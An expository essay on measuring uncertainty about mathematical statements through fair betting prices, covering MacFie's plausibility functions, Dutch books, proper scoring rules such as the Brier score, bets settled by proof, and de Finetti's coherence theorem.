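# Plausibility functions: measuring uncertainty about mathematical statements by fair bets

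## Uncertainty that a calculation could remove

The definition of π fixes its digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰, and a long enough calculation would produce it. Nobody has done that calculation, so nobody knows whether the digit is odd. Most people, if asked, would still call it an even bet, and if a reliable friend told them it was odd, they would spread their confidence equally over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Andrew MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) uses this digit as an example of a doubt that fits badly into the usual theory of probability. Nothing about the digit is random, and no observation is missing.

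A *plausibility* expresses such a doubt as a number from 0 to 1, the price an agent thinks fair for a ticket that pays 1 if a mathematical statement is true and nothing if it is false. For "the digit is odd", that price is presumably 0.5. A *plausibility function* is a rule that assigns a plausibility to every question in a class, such as all questions of the form "is digit number n of π odd?". The term has another meaning in the literature on Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on sensible reasoning. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), for example, defines a plausibility function without bets, as a function of a statement and a premise.

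People usually trace uncertainty to missing information. *Empirical uncertainty* is doubt about a fact in the outside world that nobody has observed yet, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. *Deductive uncertainty* is doubt about a statement whose truth follows from what one already knows, but which one has not worked out. Observation can resolve empirical uncertainty, while deductive uncertainty calls for thought or computation. An agent can have a great deal of one and none of the other. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent who is certain of the exact mathematical description of her universe but cannot derive most of what it implies. They call her doubt "logical uncertainty", another name for deductive uncertainty.

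By 1915, astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun shifts from orbit to orbit at a rate that Newton's theory did not account for. That year Einstein derived this anomaly from his new theory, general relativity, and grew more confident in the theory without making any new observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents the episode as a difficulty for the standard rule for revising beliefs, because under that rule beliefs change only when new evidence arrives.

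### Some ordinary cases

Suppose someone writes a hundred-digit number on a blackboard and asks whether it is prime. Everything relevant is on the board. The prime number theorem, which gives the density of primes among large numbers, implies that about one in 230 numbers of that length is prime, so 1/230 is a reasonable first price. If the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, then neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, and the price rises to about 1/92. If the sum of the digits shows that 3 does not divide it either, the price rises to about 1/61. A few seconds of arithmetic have nearly quadrupled the price without any new data, and a complete test would move it to 0 or 1.

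A programmer who has a program's full source code and input, and wants to know what it will print after a week of running, is in the same position. The code and input determine the output (assuming the program takes nothing else from outside), but there may be no quicker way to learn it than to wait the week. MacFie gives a subtler example. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the size of the input, could still be slow in practice, because that growth rate is compatible with a constant factor of 10 to the power 10!, a 1 followed by more than three and a half million zeros. Programmers usually expect such an algorithm to be fast and regard such a factor as wildly implausible, because they have so often seen this growth rate and good performance go together.

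Open conjectures are the most familiar case. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. They talk about such conjectures with more or less confidence, though rarely in figures. MacFie suspects that they are unsure what "a 60% chance" would mean for a statement with nothing random about it. Anyone can write down a calculation that is certain to find the digit of π, but nobody knows whether a calculation could settle Goldbach's conjecture. A search through the even numbers would reach a counterexample if the conjecture were false, but it would run forever if the conjecture were true, and a proof may not exist.

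### Terms from the theory of belief

Bayesian epistemology is the study of degrees of belief, or *credences*. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bets give the number a practical meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation. She is willing to pay 75 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if A is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if A is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys both, she spends 105 dollars, gets 100 back, and loses 5 dollars whether or not A is true.

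A combination of bets like this, which the agent would accept individually but which together are certain to lose her money, is called a *Dutch book*. Prices that allow no Dutch book are *coherent*. The agent's two prices would have been coherent if she had valued the second ticket at 25 dollars. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea to make the classic argument that credences should obey the laws of probability.

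The trouble with the digit of π follows from those laws. An agent who obeys them divides a total credence of 1 among the possibilities she considers, and her credence in a statement is the sum of her credences in the possibilities where it is true. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so her credence in it must be 1. She must also give credence 1 to anything that follows from what she is already certain of. *Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent is certain of every logical consequence of what she knows. A logically omniscient agent who knew the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic would give "the digit is odd" a credence of exactly 1 or 0.

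In terms of bets, 0.5 looks like a mistake. If the digit is even, a ticket on "odd" bought for half a dollar loses half a dollar in every possible state of the world, so this one purchase is already a Dutch book. Demski and Garrabrant conclude more generally that only an agent who knows all the consequences of her beliefs is safe from every Dutch book, because anyone who has reasoned further than she has can set one up against her.

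Still, few people would call the bettor irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a logical truth, as a four-row table shows. The student is surely not irrational to be less than certain before filling in the first row, or to grow surer as each row comes out true. Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal that people fall short of, while others, including Pettigrew, weaken the theory to permit the student's doubt. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised the same difficulty in the 1960s with a bet on a remote digit of π.

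Assigning each parity of the digit a probability of 0.5 and otherwise reasoning as before leads to absurd results. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki page on an online forum about rationality, gives an example. Let P be the true statement about the digit's parity and Q the false one. A bettor who does not know which is which gives Q a probability of 0.5. But in classical logic a false statement implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A 0.5 chance of a billion dollars is worth 500 million, so the bettor should be willing to pay that much for the bet. The mistake is to assume that the bettor does not know the digit's parity but knows everything that either answer would imply. A theory that allows this ignorance must also limit the bettor's knowledge of the implications.

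### Terms from the theory of computation

Theoretical computer science provides a measure of work, which we need to say how much an agent can work out. An *algorithm* is a procedure that a machine could follow step by step, such as long division. A *decision problem* is a class of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. For example, "Is n prime?" is a decision problem whose inputs are the whole numbers. One can identify it with the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, which are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on.

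A decision problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every one of its questions correctly after finitely many steps, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. Primality is decidable, since one can try all the smaller numbers as divisors. The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm gets every case right. The distinction matters for betting because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation is never settled. MacFie restricts his theory to decidable problems partly for reasons of this sort.

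A calculation that ends after finitely many steps can still take far too long to carry out. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² multiplications of single digits, so going from ten digits to twenty quadruples the work. The simplest way to test whether an n-digit number is prime is to try every divisor up to its square root. This takes up to about 10 to the power n/2 divisions, so going from ten digits to twenty multiplies the work by a hundred thousand. (Much faster primality tests exist.) Computer scientists commonly use polynomial time as the formal definition of "feasible". The convention is rough, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ also qualifies, but it gives a definite meaning to the claim that an agent could not have been expected to know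 the answer.

### What MacFie set out to find

The idea of attaching probabilities to unproved statements is older than MacFie's paper. In a 1951 text, Kurt Gödel considered the statement that for each n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²-th digits of π is not 0. He thought that its probability converges toward 1 as one verifies it for larger n. The logician George Boolos, commenting on that passage, wondered whether such a probability makes sense and, if it does, for which n it would pass 0.999. MacFie, who first posted his paper in 2017 and last revised it in December 2019, turns Boolos's worry into a question about norms. Assuming that people can state fair prices for bets on mathematical statements, he asks what constraints those prices should meet and what mathematical structure results.

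His approach relies on an analogy with proofs. One can read Bayesian theory as a proof whose premise is uncertainty about the physical world, whose steps are arguments about rational betting, and whose conclusion is that degrees of belief form a probability. A proof can be used in a new area in two ways. The first is to show that the premise holds there too and then take over the conclusion. For mathematics, this means inventing something that plays the part of missing information, for example by treating each complete formal theory, one that settles every sentence of its language, as a possible state of the world about which the agent is ignorant. The second is to imitate the proof by starting from deductive uncertainty, adapting each step to it, and accepting whatever conclusion results, even if that is no longer probability theory.

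MacFie takes the second route. Fair bets still apply, since a person can name a price for a ticket on a theorem as readily as for one on the weather. Coherence and the standard rule for revising beliefs do not automatically carry over, because the arguments for them rest on assumptions that may fail for an agent with limited powers of reasoning. The amount of computation available also matters, since an agent with no limit on it could work out every answer and price each ticket at 0 or 1. MacFie concludes that a theory of deductive uncertainty has to rank plausibility functions by quality and specify how to weigh that quality against the computation they require. The drawback of this approach is that he has to find out which theorems of probability still hold, when he could have used several centuries of them by assuming a probability from the start. He presents his own model as one part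 of a larger goal, a full theory of decision that accounts for the resources used in reasoning.

There are now four competing views of what these prices should be like. The oldest is that they must be coherent in mathematics as everywhere else, so doubt about a theorem is at best an excusable failure to meet an ideal. MacFie holds that one should rate a rule on a whole class of questions, because the best possible number for any single question is its truth value, 0 or 1. Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a third approach, logical induction, in 2016. It puts a market price on every sentence of a formal language, including undecidable ones, and weakens the demand for coherence so that only bets someone could find with limited computation count against the prices. Sceptics, who hold the fourth view, accept that mathematicians are more confident of some conjectures than of others, but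 distrust any exact number offered as a measure of the difference.

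## How a fair bet turns belief into a number

### Price and odds

To find an agent's fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a statement is true, we can ask her to name a price and let someone else decide whether she buys or sells at it. If she names more than she thinks the ticket is worth, she may have to buy it for too much, and if she names less, she may have to sell it for too little. Her safest answer is the price at which she does not mind which side she gets, and that price is her plausibility for the statement. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, express the same idea as a ratio. If a bet costs C and pays S when the statement is true, and the agent is equally willing to buy or sell it, her betting rate is C/S. The definition assumes that this ratio is the same for all bets she considers fair.

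Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, explain why a statement has only one fair price. An agent who prefers betting on a statement to betting against it at some price will also prefer it at any lower price, because she gains more if the statement is true and loses less if it is false. At a price of 0 she has nothing to lose by betting on it, and at a price of 1 she has nothing to gain. Her preference therefore switches exactly once somewhere between 0 and 1.

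De Finetti's betting scheme, which Flaminio and his co-authors reconstruct, also uses small stakes, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has just won a fortune. It assumes that the bettors have no computational limits. In mathematics, that assumption would leave no doubt to measure, so MacFie drops it and keeps the rest of the scheme.

Bookmakers usually quote odds. At odds of 3 to 1 against a statement, a bettor risks 1 dollar to win 3. She contributes one of the four dollars at stake, so she pays 1/4 for each dollar the bet could return. In general, odds of a to b against a statement correspond to a price of b/(a + b). A price of p corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against, so a price of 0.2 gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, against.

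### A wager on a licence plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) opens with a bet of this kind. You are walking with a friend when a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate. Your friend claims that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and offers you odds of 10 to 1. If you accept, you win 10 dollars for a prime and lose 1 dollar for a composite. This is the same as buying eleven tickets on "7614829 is prime" for 1/11 of a dollar each. You break even on average if the chance of a prime is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

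According to the prime number theorem, about one in ln n of the numbers near a large number n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 7614829 the logarithm is about 15.85, so the first estimate is 6.3 per cent, and on that figure you should refuse the bet. But the last digit, 9, rules out 2 and 5 as divisors, and the sum of the digits, 37, rules out 3. Every prime except 2 is among the odd numbers, which are half of all numbers, so ruling out 2 doubles the estimate. Ruling out 3 multiplies it by 3/2 and ruling out 5 by 5/4, for a combined factor of 3.75. Kosoy and Appel round the first estimate to 0.06 and get about 22 per cent. Without rounding, the result is about 23.7 per cent.

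At 22 per cent, the expected gain is 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 1 = 1.42 dollars for each dollar risked. With the unrounded figure it is about 1.60 dollars. Accepting is therefore a good decision, even though you will lose because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. You could not distinguish this number by your arithmetic from others of about the same size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and nearly a quarter of those are prime. Someone who accepted the same offer on all of them would make a large profit.

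A little more work would have made the estimate worse. The next prime, 7, does not divide the number either, which raises the unrounded figure to 27.6 per cent. Both factors are prime, so no prime below 271 divides the number, and each failed division raises the plausibility further. It would reach a little over 60 per cent after 57 failures, then fall to 0 when the 58th division, by 271, succeeded. So a plausibility can move away from the truth for a long time even when every step of reasoning is sound.

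### Lotteries and penalties

Another way to get the same number from an agent is to compare the statement with a lottery. An urn holds 100 balls, some of them red, and she chooses between getting 1 dollar if 7614829 is prime and getting 1 dollar if a ball drawn at random is red. If she prefers the urn when it has 30 red balls and the statement when it has 15, some number in between will leave her indifferent. If that number is 22, her plausibility for the statement is 0.22. Because the prize is the same either way, her choice doesn't depend on how much she values money or whether she likes risk.

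The other way is to ask her for a number x and charge her a penalty that depends on x and on the truth. MacFie writes the penalty as B(1, x) if the statement is true and B(0, x) if it is false. Suppose that the agent regards the statement as she would an event with chance y. If she reports x, she expects a penalty of

y · B(1, x) + (1 − y) · B(0, x).

The rule B is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if, for every y, this expression is smallest only at x = y. Under such a rule, the agent expects to do best by reporting exactly what she believes.

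Many natural penalties fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the truth, which is 1 − x if the statement is true and x if it is false. The expected penalty is then y(1 − x) + (1 − y)x = y + (1 − 2y)x. If y is 0.22, this comes to 0.22 + 0.56x, so the agent does best to exaggerate by reporting 0 instead of 0.22.

The *Brier score* squares the distance, so the penalty is (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. The expected penalty is

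y(1 − x)² + (1 − y)x² = y − 2xy + x² = (x − y)² + y(1 − y).

The agent cannot change the last term, y(1 − y). The term (x − y)² is never negative and is 0 only if x = y, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With y at 0.22, an honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.17, a report of 0 has 0.22, and a report of 0.5 has 0.25. Since 7614829 is in fact composite, the honest bettor's actual penalty is 0.22², or about 0.05. Other rules, such as the logarithmic score, are also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln x for a true statement and −ln(1 − x) for a false one, so an agent who gave a true statement a plausibility of 0 would face an infinite penalty. Kosoy and Appel choose the squared error because, they say, it is the only rule that also rewards honesty about expected values in general, such as the expected size of a quantity that is hard to compute.

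The Brier score is related to the profit from bets at random prices. Suppose a machine draws a price q at random between 0 and 1, and the agent buys the ticket at that price whenever q is below her stated number x. Averaged over all possible prices, her profit is x − x²/2 if the statement is true and −x²/2 if it is false. In both cases this is half the truth value (1 or 0) minus half her Brier score. The number with the best expected score is therefore also the one with the best expected profit. MacFie notes that one can construct a suitable decision problem in this way for any proper scoring rule.

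He also claims that bets and scoring rules remain equivalent when the agent's computing power is limited, because both give her a simple decision in which only the mathematical question is hard. He is right that the decision is simple, since an agent who has settled on 0.22 needs hardly any arithmetic to see which tickets to buy or what to report. However, the calculation above weighted truth by 0.22 and falsity by 0.78, as though chance had decided whether 7614829 is prime. Because the number is not prime, the report that actually minimises the penalty is 0. An honest report is best only by the agent's own estimate, and both methods assume that she has one and treats it like the known chance in a lottery.

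The equivalence can also break down if she can calculate before she answers. Suppose that finding out whether 7614829 is prime would take effort that she values at 25 cents. Under a Brier score charged in dollars, she expects to lose 17 cents if she answers at once and nothing if she calculates first, so she reports 0.22 without calculating. Suppose instead that she is offered a ticket for 22 cents that she may either buy or sell. Without calculating, she expects to gain nothing. If she calculates first, she will buy if the number is prime and gain 78 cents, or sell if it is composite and gain 22 cents, for an expected gain of 34 cents. She therefore does the calculation, and her price falls to 0. Doubling the Brier penalty would make the two incentives equal again. MacFie's claim therefore holds for a fixed amount of calculation, and a plausibility means little unless one knows that amount.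 His own theory fixes the amount by considering only methods that stay within a given limit on resources.

### When the offer disturbs the belief

Ramsey recognised in 1926 that proposing a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, just as introducing a charge to measure an electric field alters the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson turn his remark into a general objection. Whether an agent accepts a bet on A depends on how strongly she would believe A once she could bet on it, and on how her betting would affect whether A is true. Her choice therefore may not reveal how strongly she believed A before the bet was offered. In one of their examples, a person who is fairly sure that she will fall asleep tonight might lie awake if she had money riding on it.

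Mathematics is largely immune to that sort of trouble, since no bet can change the factors of 7614829. But it is very exposed to another problem, because the offer of a bet can itself be evidence. Kosoy and Appel have to stipulate that your friend is bad at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. Suppose a friend who was guessing would always offer the bet, but one who had calculated the answer would offer it only if the number was composite. If you start with a 22 per cent probability that the number is prime, you should still accept odds of 10 to 1 as long as you think the chance that your friend has calculated is less than about 65 per cent. At 4 to 1, which is closer to the fair odds, you should refuse if that chance is above about 11 per cent, and at the fair odds you should refuse if there is any chance at all.

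If your friend wanted to buy the ticket from you instead, the same suspicion would make you raise your estimate and ask for more. Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that there may be no price at which an agent would both buy and sell, and therefore no betting rate. They also describe a bookmaker who insists that you agree to a price before he tells you which side you will take. His offer gives you no evidence about whether the statement is true, so your belief stays the same, but you would still be wise to refuse because he may know more than you do. The same procedure made the agent name her fair price at the start of this section, and it works only if the person who chooses the side has no better information. Anyone with a phone can get better information about a seven-digit number, though it may be hard to get about the weather.

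Offering someone a bet also gives them a reason to calculate the answer. Ruling out every possible factor of 7614829 by hand could take about 400 divisions by primes, which is over an hour's work at ten seconds each. Finding out before you bet would save your stake in the 78 per cent of cases in which the number is composite. Few people would do an hour's arithmetic to save an average of 78 cents on a 1-dollar stake, but most would do it to save an average of 780 dollars on a 1,000-dollar stake. De Finetti wanted small stakes because of the way people value money. In mathematics, small stakes also give the agent little reason to calculate away the uncertainty that the bet is meant to measure.

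Choosing a different price does not solve this problem, because the incentive to calculate is strongest at the fair price. If the agent can buy or sell at 22 cents, knowing the answer is worth 34 cents to her, as above. At 5 cents, she will buy even without calculating, and knowing the answer is worth only about 8 cents. To decide whether to calculate, she also has to estimate how long it would take and how likely it is to change her mind, and these estimates also take thought. MacFie faces a similar regress when a theorist has to judge which rule for setting plausibilities is best. He stops it by assuming that the theorist can carry out whatever analysis this requires.

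Defenders of betting can reply that bets measure belief and need not be the same thing as belief. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared betting rates to a thermometer, which is useful even though it works only within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the analogy fails because the offer of a bet could carry information about any proposition, so there is no safe range. They prefer to define belief by its function, which is to track the truth and guide action, and they suggest that a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score might capture the truth-tracking part.

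Their objection is strong against anyone who *defines* a belief as a disposition to bet, but weaker against an experimenter who is careful about where the offers come from. If one machine chooses the number at random and another chooses the price, neither choice is evidence about whether the number is prime. The agent could still calculate, but the experimenter can limit the agent's time. The bet then measures what she believes after, say, thirty seconds of thought, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. It does not provide a single number that represents her belief regardless of how long she has thought.

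### Which statements a bet can settle

Settling a bet requires a way to determine who won. De Finetti required the parties to agree in advance on the circumstances that would verify or refute the statement. Kosoy and Appel use three examples to show how much mathematical statements differ in this respect.

A bet on "7614829 is prime" causes no difficulty, because a direct test will settle it and we can know in advance the maximum time the test could take.

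A bet on "There are no odd perfect numbers" is harder to settle. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knows whether any odd number has this property. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a search would eventually find a counterexample if there is one but could never show that there is none, and nobody knows whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find. Kosoy and Appel add that a proof decides the bet only for people who are certain that its axioms are consistent, since contradictory axioms can prove anything. They argue that our confidence in the consistency of the more abstract axiom systems rests on experience and falls short of certainty.

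The last example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. There is no direct way to check this statement or its negation. Logicians have also shown that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it, so a bet that relied on a proof from those axioms would never pay out.

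Flaminio and colleagues build a similar classification into their definition of probability. They call a sentence a *fact* if the bettors' present information decides it, an *event* if it is still open but every state of information that would decide it is within their reach, and *inaccessible* if no such state is within their reach. Facts have a price of 0 or 1, and events can have any price in between. Inaccessible sentences have a price of 0, because nobody should pay for a ticket that can never win. Their model has only finitely many basic sentences, so it does not directly cover arithmetic, but the categories transfer easily. The sentence "7614829 is prime" is an event for the two friends and becomes a fact once they divide by 271. If bets are settled by proof from the standard axioms, the continuum hypothesis is inaccessible, so it and its negation both have a price of 0.

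No known method could compute the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ in any realistic amount of time, so someone hoping to collect on a ticket for "the digit is odd" is in the same position as someone with a ticket on the continuum hypothesis. People who call it an even bet are presumably imagining that somebody will reveal the answer. The fair price for such digits is the price in an imaginary bet, because the experimenter with her two machines could never pay out.

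### Tickets that pay only on proof

One could write this limitation into the contract, so that a ticket on A pays when someone proves A and a ticket on "not A" pays when someone refutes A. Suppose a mathematician is 90 per cent confident that there are no odd perfect numbers. She thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that someone will prove this in the next fifty years, a 3 per cent chance that someone will refute it, and an 85 per cent chance that it will still be open. If the tickets expire after fifty years, she should pay 12 cents for a ticket on the statement and 3 cents for one on its negation. (Assume that winning tickets also pay interest to compensate her for the wait.) The two prices add up to 15 cents, although she is certain that one of the two statements is true.

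Someone who buys both tickets for 15 cents is not sure to collect a dollar. If they were, they would make an easy profit, and the prices would be incoherent by ordinary standards. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, argues that such prices are rational because a bet is settled only when, or if, people come to know the outcome. In his example, a murder may never be solved, so a sensible person might offer less than 50 cents each for a ticket on the suspect's guilt and a ticket on his innocence.

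Weatherson connects these prices with intuitionistic logic, a logic that many of its supporters base on the idea that a statement is assertible only if one has a proof of it. In this logic "A or not A" is not automatically valid, because we may have neither a proof of A nor a refutation. He keeps the laws of probability but lets them refer to whichever logic one adopts. Logical truths have probability 1 and logical falsehoods 0. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Finally,

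Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

If B is "not A", the right-hand side is 1 + 0 in classical logic, because "A or not A" is a logical truth and "A and not A" is a logical falsehood. The probabilities of A and "not A" therefore add up to 1. In intuitionistic logic, "A and not A" still has probability 0, but "A or not A" can have any probability up to 1. The mathematician's prices fit this pattern, since her price for "A or not A" is 0.15, the chance that someone settles the question within fifty years.

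Weatherson supports these laws with a betting argument of his own. He calls an agent incoherent if she values one collection of tickets more highly than another that is certain to pay at least as much. He proves that an agent is coherent exactly when her prices obey the intuitionistic version of the laws. The proof assumes that she values a collection at the sum of its tickets' values, which he admits is unrealistic.

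The result also depends on Weatherson's rule that a ticket on "A or B" pays only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B pays. But mathematicians ordinarily accept "A or not A" for any statement A without further proof. If a ticket on it paid on an ordinary proof, it would pay at once and so cost a full dollar, while the tickets on A and "not A" would still cost 15 cents together. The intuitionistic laws therefore describe bets settled by proof only if the judge uses an intuitionistic standard of proof. Under the usual standard, prices break both the classical and the intuitionistic forms of the addition law.

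Weatherson takes from Gilbert Harman the idea that a bet is won when the statement becomes assertible, but Harman used it in 1983 for nearly the opposite purpose. He objected to basing the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" on degrees of belief because this would lead to intuitionistic logic, which he considered a mistake. Williams (2013) is closer to Weatherson, arguing in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that anyone who seriously doubts that "A or not A" holds in every case cannot also think that rationality requires being certain of it. But the mathematician in the example has no such doubt. Her prices are low because she expects the bets never to be won, and they would be just as low if she had never heard of intuitionistic logic.

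Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, replies to a related proposal by Weatherson, for a logic in which some statements are neither true nor false. He finds that the betting argument supports different kinds of probability depending on what happens to the bet when the statement has no truth value. The ticket could pay nothing or part of the prize, or the parties could call the bet off. The same choices exist for a question that is still open after fifty years, and they lead the mathematician to quite different prices for the ticket.

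| If the question is still open after fifty years | Price of "there are none" | Price of "there is one" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket pays nothing | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The ticket pays half a dollar | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| The buyer gets her money back | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last two contracts restore the sum of 1, but none of the three gives 0.90, her confidence that there are no odd perfect numbers. The refund comes closest, and would give 0.90 if the question were equally likely to be settled whether the statement was true or false. But by her own figures, the chance of a proof in fifty years is about 13 per cent if the statement is true (0.12 out of 0.90), and the chance of a refutation is 30 per cent if it is false (0.03 out of 0.10). The refund price therefore depends both on how confident she is in the statement and on whether she thinks a proof or a refutation would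 be easier to find.

Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, are more sceptical still. They doubt that the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are of much use outside classical logic. If a statement can have a third status besides true and false, even an agent who knew everything might have reason to give it a credence of 0, ½ or 1, or no credence at all, depending on how one interprets that status. The logic's truth tables do not determine which of these is right, so they cannot determine what a ticket should pay.

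Betting on a conjecture can also affect the chance of a payout when a proof settles the bet, much as in the case of the person who bets on falling asleep. A mathematician who holds many tickets on a conjecture can work harder on a proof. Mathematics seemed to have escaped this problem because nobody can make an odd perfect number exist by betting on it.

These difficulties largely disappear for questions that an algorithm is certain to answer in a reasonable time. Even intuitionists accept that 7614829 is either prime or not prime, because they have a method for finding out which. The bettors can use that method whenever they like, so one of the two tickets is sure to pay, and the ticket prices should add up to 1 in either logic.

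## The view that beliefs about mathematics must be coherent

### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti treated betting as a game, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, describe with two players, a Bookie and a Gambler. The Bookie names a price p for each quantity X on a list. The Gambler then picks some of these quantities and sets a stake α for each. On each bet the Bookie receives

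α · (X(ω) − p),

where ω is the state of the world and X(ω) is the value of X in that state. If X is a statement, its value is 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. With a positive stake the Bookie buys α tickets at her own price, and with a negative stake she sells them. Her prices are incoherent if the Gambler can find a finite set of stakes that costs her at least some fixed sum in every state.

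De Finetti's theorem is that prices are coherent exactly when they are all expected values under a single probability distribution over the states. The coherent price of a statement is therefore its probability. Similarly, if the players cancel a bet on A unless B is true, the bet's coherent price is the conditional probability of A given B.

Half of the proof is short. If every price is an expected value under the same distribution, each bet has an expected payoff of zero, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff, so no such combination exists.

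The other half needs a way to build a Dutch book against any other prices. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a certain horse wins, and another pays a dollar if it finishes in the first three. The two payouts form a point, which is (1, 1) if the horse wins, (0, 1) if it comes second or third, and (0, 0) if it does worse. A probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, and the matching prices are the weighted average of the three points. The coherent pairs of prices therefore fill the triangle whose corners are these points. With more tickets, the triangle becomes a solid with more corners, called a convex hull.

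*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) uses prices of 0.95 and 0.55 for two events, the first of which implies the second, as a win implies a top-three finish. The point (0.95, 0.55) lies outside the triangle of coherent prices, and the nearest point inside it is (0.75, 0.75). The differences, +0.20 and −0.20, are the stakes the Gambler needs for a sure profit. The Bookie buys a fifth of a ticket on a win for 19 cents and sells a fifth of a ticket on a top-three finish for 11 cents. She loses 28 cents if the horse comes second or third and 8 cents otherwise.

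The recipe works for any finite number of statements. Let p be the list of the Bookie's prices, g the nearest point in the convex hull, and v the corner for the actual state. Because the hull has no dents, the line from g to any corner makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from g to p. In symbols, (p − g)·(v − g) ≤ 0, where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. If the Gambler uses p − g as his stakes, the Bookie's payoff is

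(p − g)·(v − p) = (p − g)·(v − g) − |p − g|² ≤ −|p − g|².

So she loses at least the squared distance between her prices and the nearest coherent ones. For the horse, that is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, the 8 cents above.

### Accuracy instead of money

Because a willingness to accept bad bets may not reflect the quality of a person's beliefs, Predd and colleagues prove a counterpart that involves no betting. They give each stated number a penalty under a strictly proper scoring rule and add up the penalties. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every state. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every state.

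With the Brier score, the rival is again the nearest point of the triangle.

| Result of the race | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The horse wins | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| It comes second or third | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| It does worse | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The improvement is at least 0.08 in every row, which is the squared distance given earlier. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace ordinary distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure built from the scoring rule, and the argument is much the same.

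Their proof assumes that the rule is continuous and that the total penalty is the sum of the separate penalties. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pettigrew later announced a proof without the second assumption, but it was flawed, and Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. The accuracy argument for coherence thus rests on fairly weak assumptions about how to measure accuracy.

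The argument is persuasive in the horse race partly because the better forecast is easy to find. Anyone who notices that a horse cannot win without finishing in the first three can see that 0.95 for winning and 0.55 for finishing in the first three cannot both be right, and can change both to 0.75 without learning anything about horses.

### Why arithmetic leaves no room for doubt

The sixth decimal of π is 2 in every state, because this is a mathematical fact. The convex hull for a ticket on "it is 2" is therefore a single point, and the only coherent price is 1. A Bookie who sells the ticket for 0.10 loses 0.90 whatever happens.

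Suppose that she has no idea what the digit is and prices each of the ten possibilities at 0.10. Her prices add up to 1, as the prices of ten exclusive possibilities should, but they are still incoherent. Her total Brier penalty is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 in every state, and the forecast that beats hers in every state is the right answer, which gives "2" a price of 1 and the other digits 0. In the horse race she could have found the better forecast by thinking about her own prices, but here she can identify it only by finding the digit. The same theorem is therefore a much weaker criticism of her here than in the horse race.

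The demand for coherence also applies well beyond digits. If A entails B, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Corfield points out in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001) that such an agent must therefore be at least as confident of Fermat's Last Theorem as of the axioms from which it follows. The same requirement would have applied during the sixty years of work that led up to Andrew Wiles's proof. A mathematician who met this standard could reject every false lemma immediately. Real mathematicians spend years on hunches, some of them wrong, and Corfield sees no reason to call them irrational for it.

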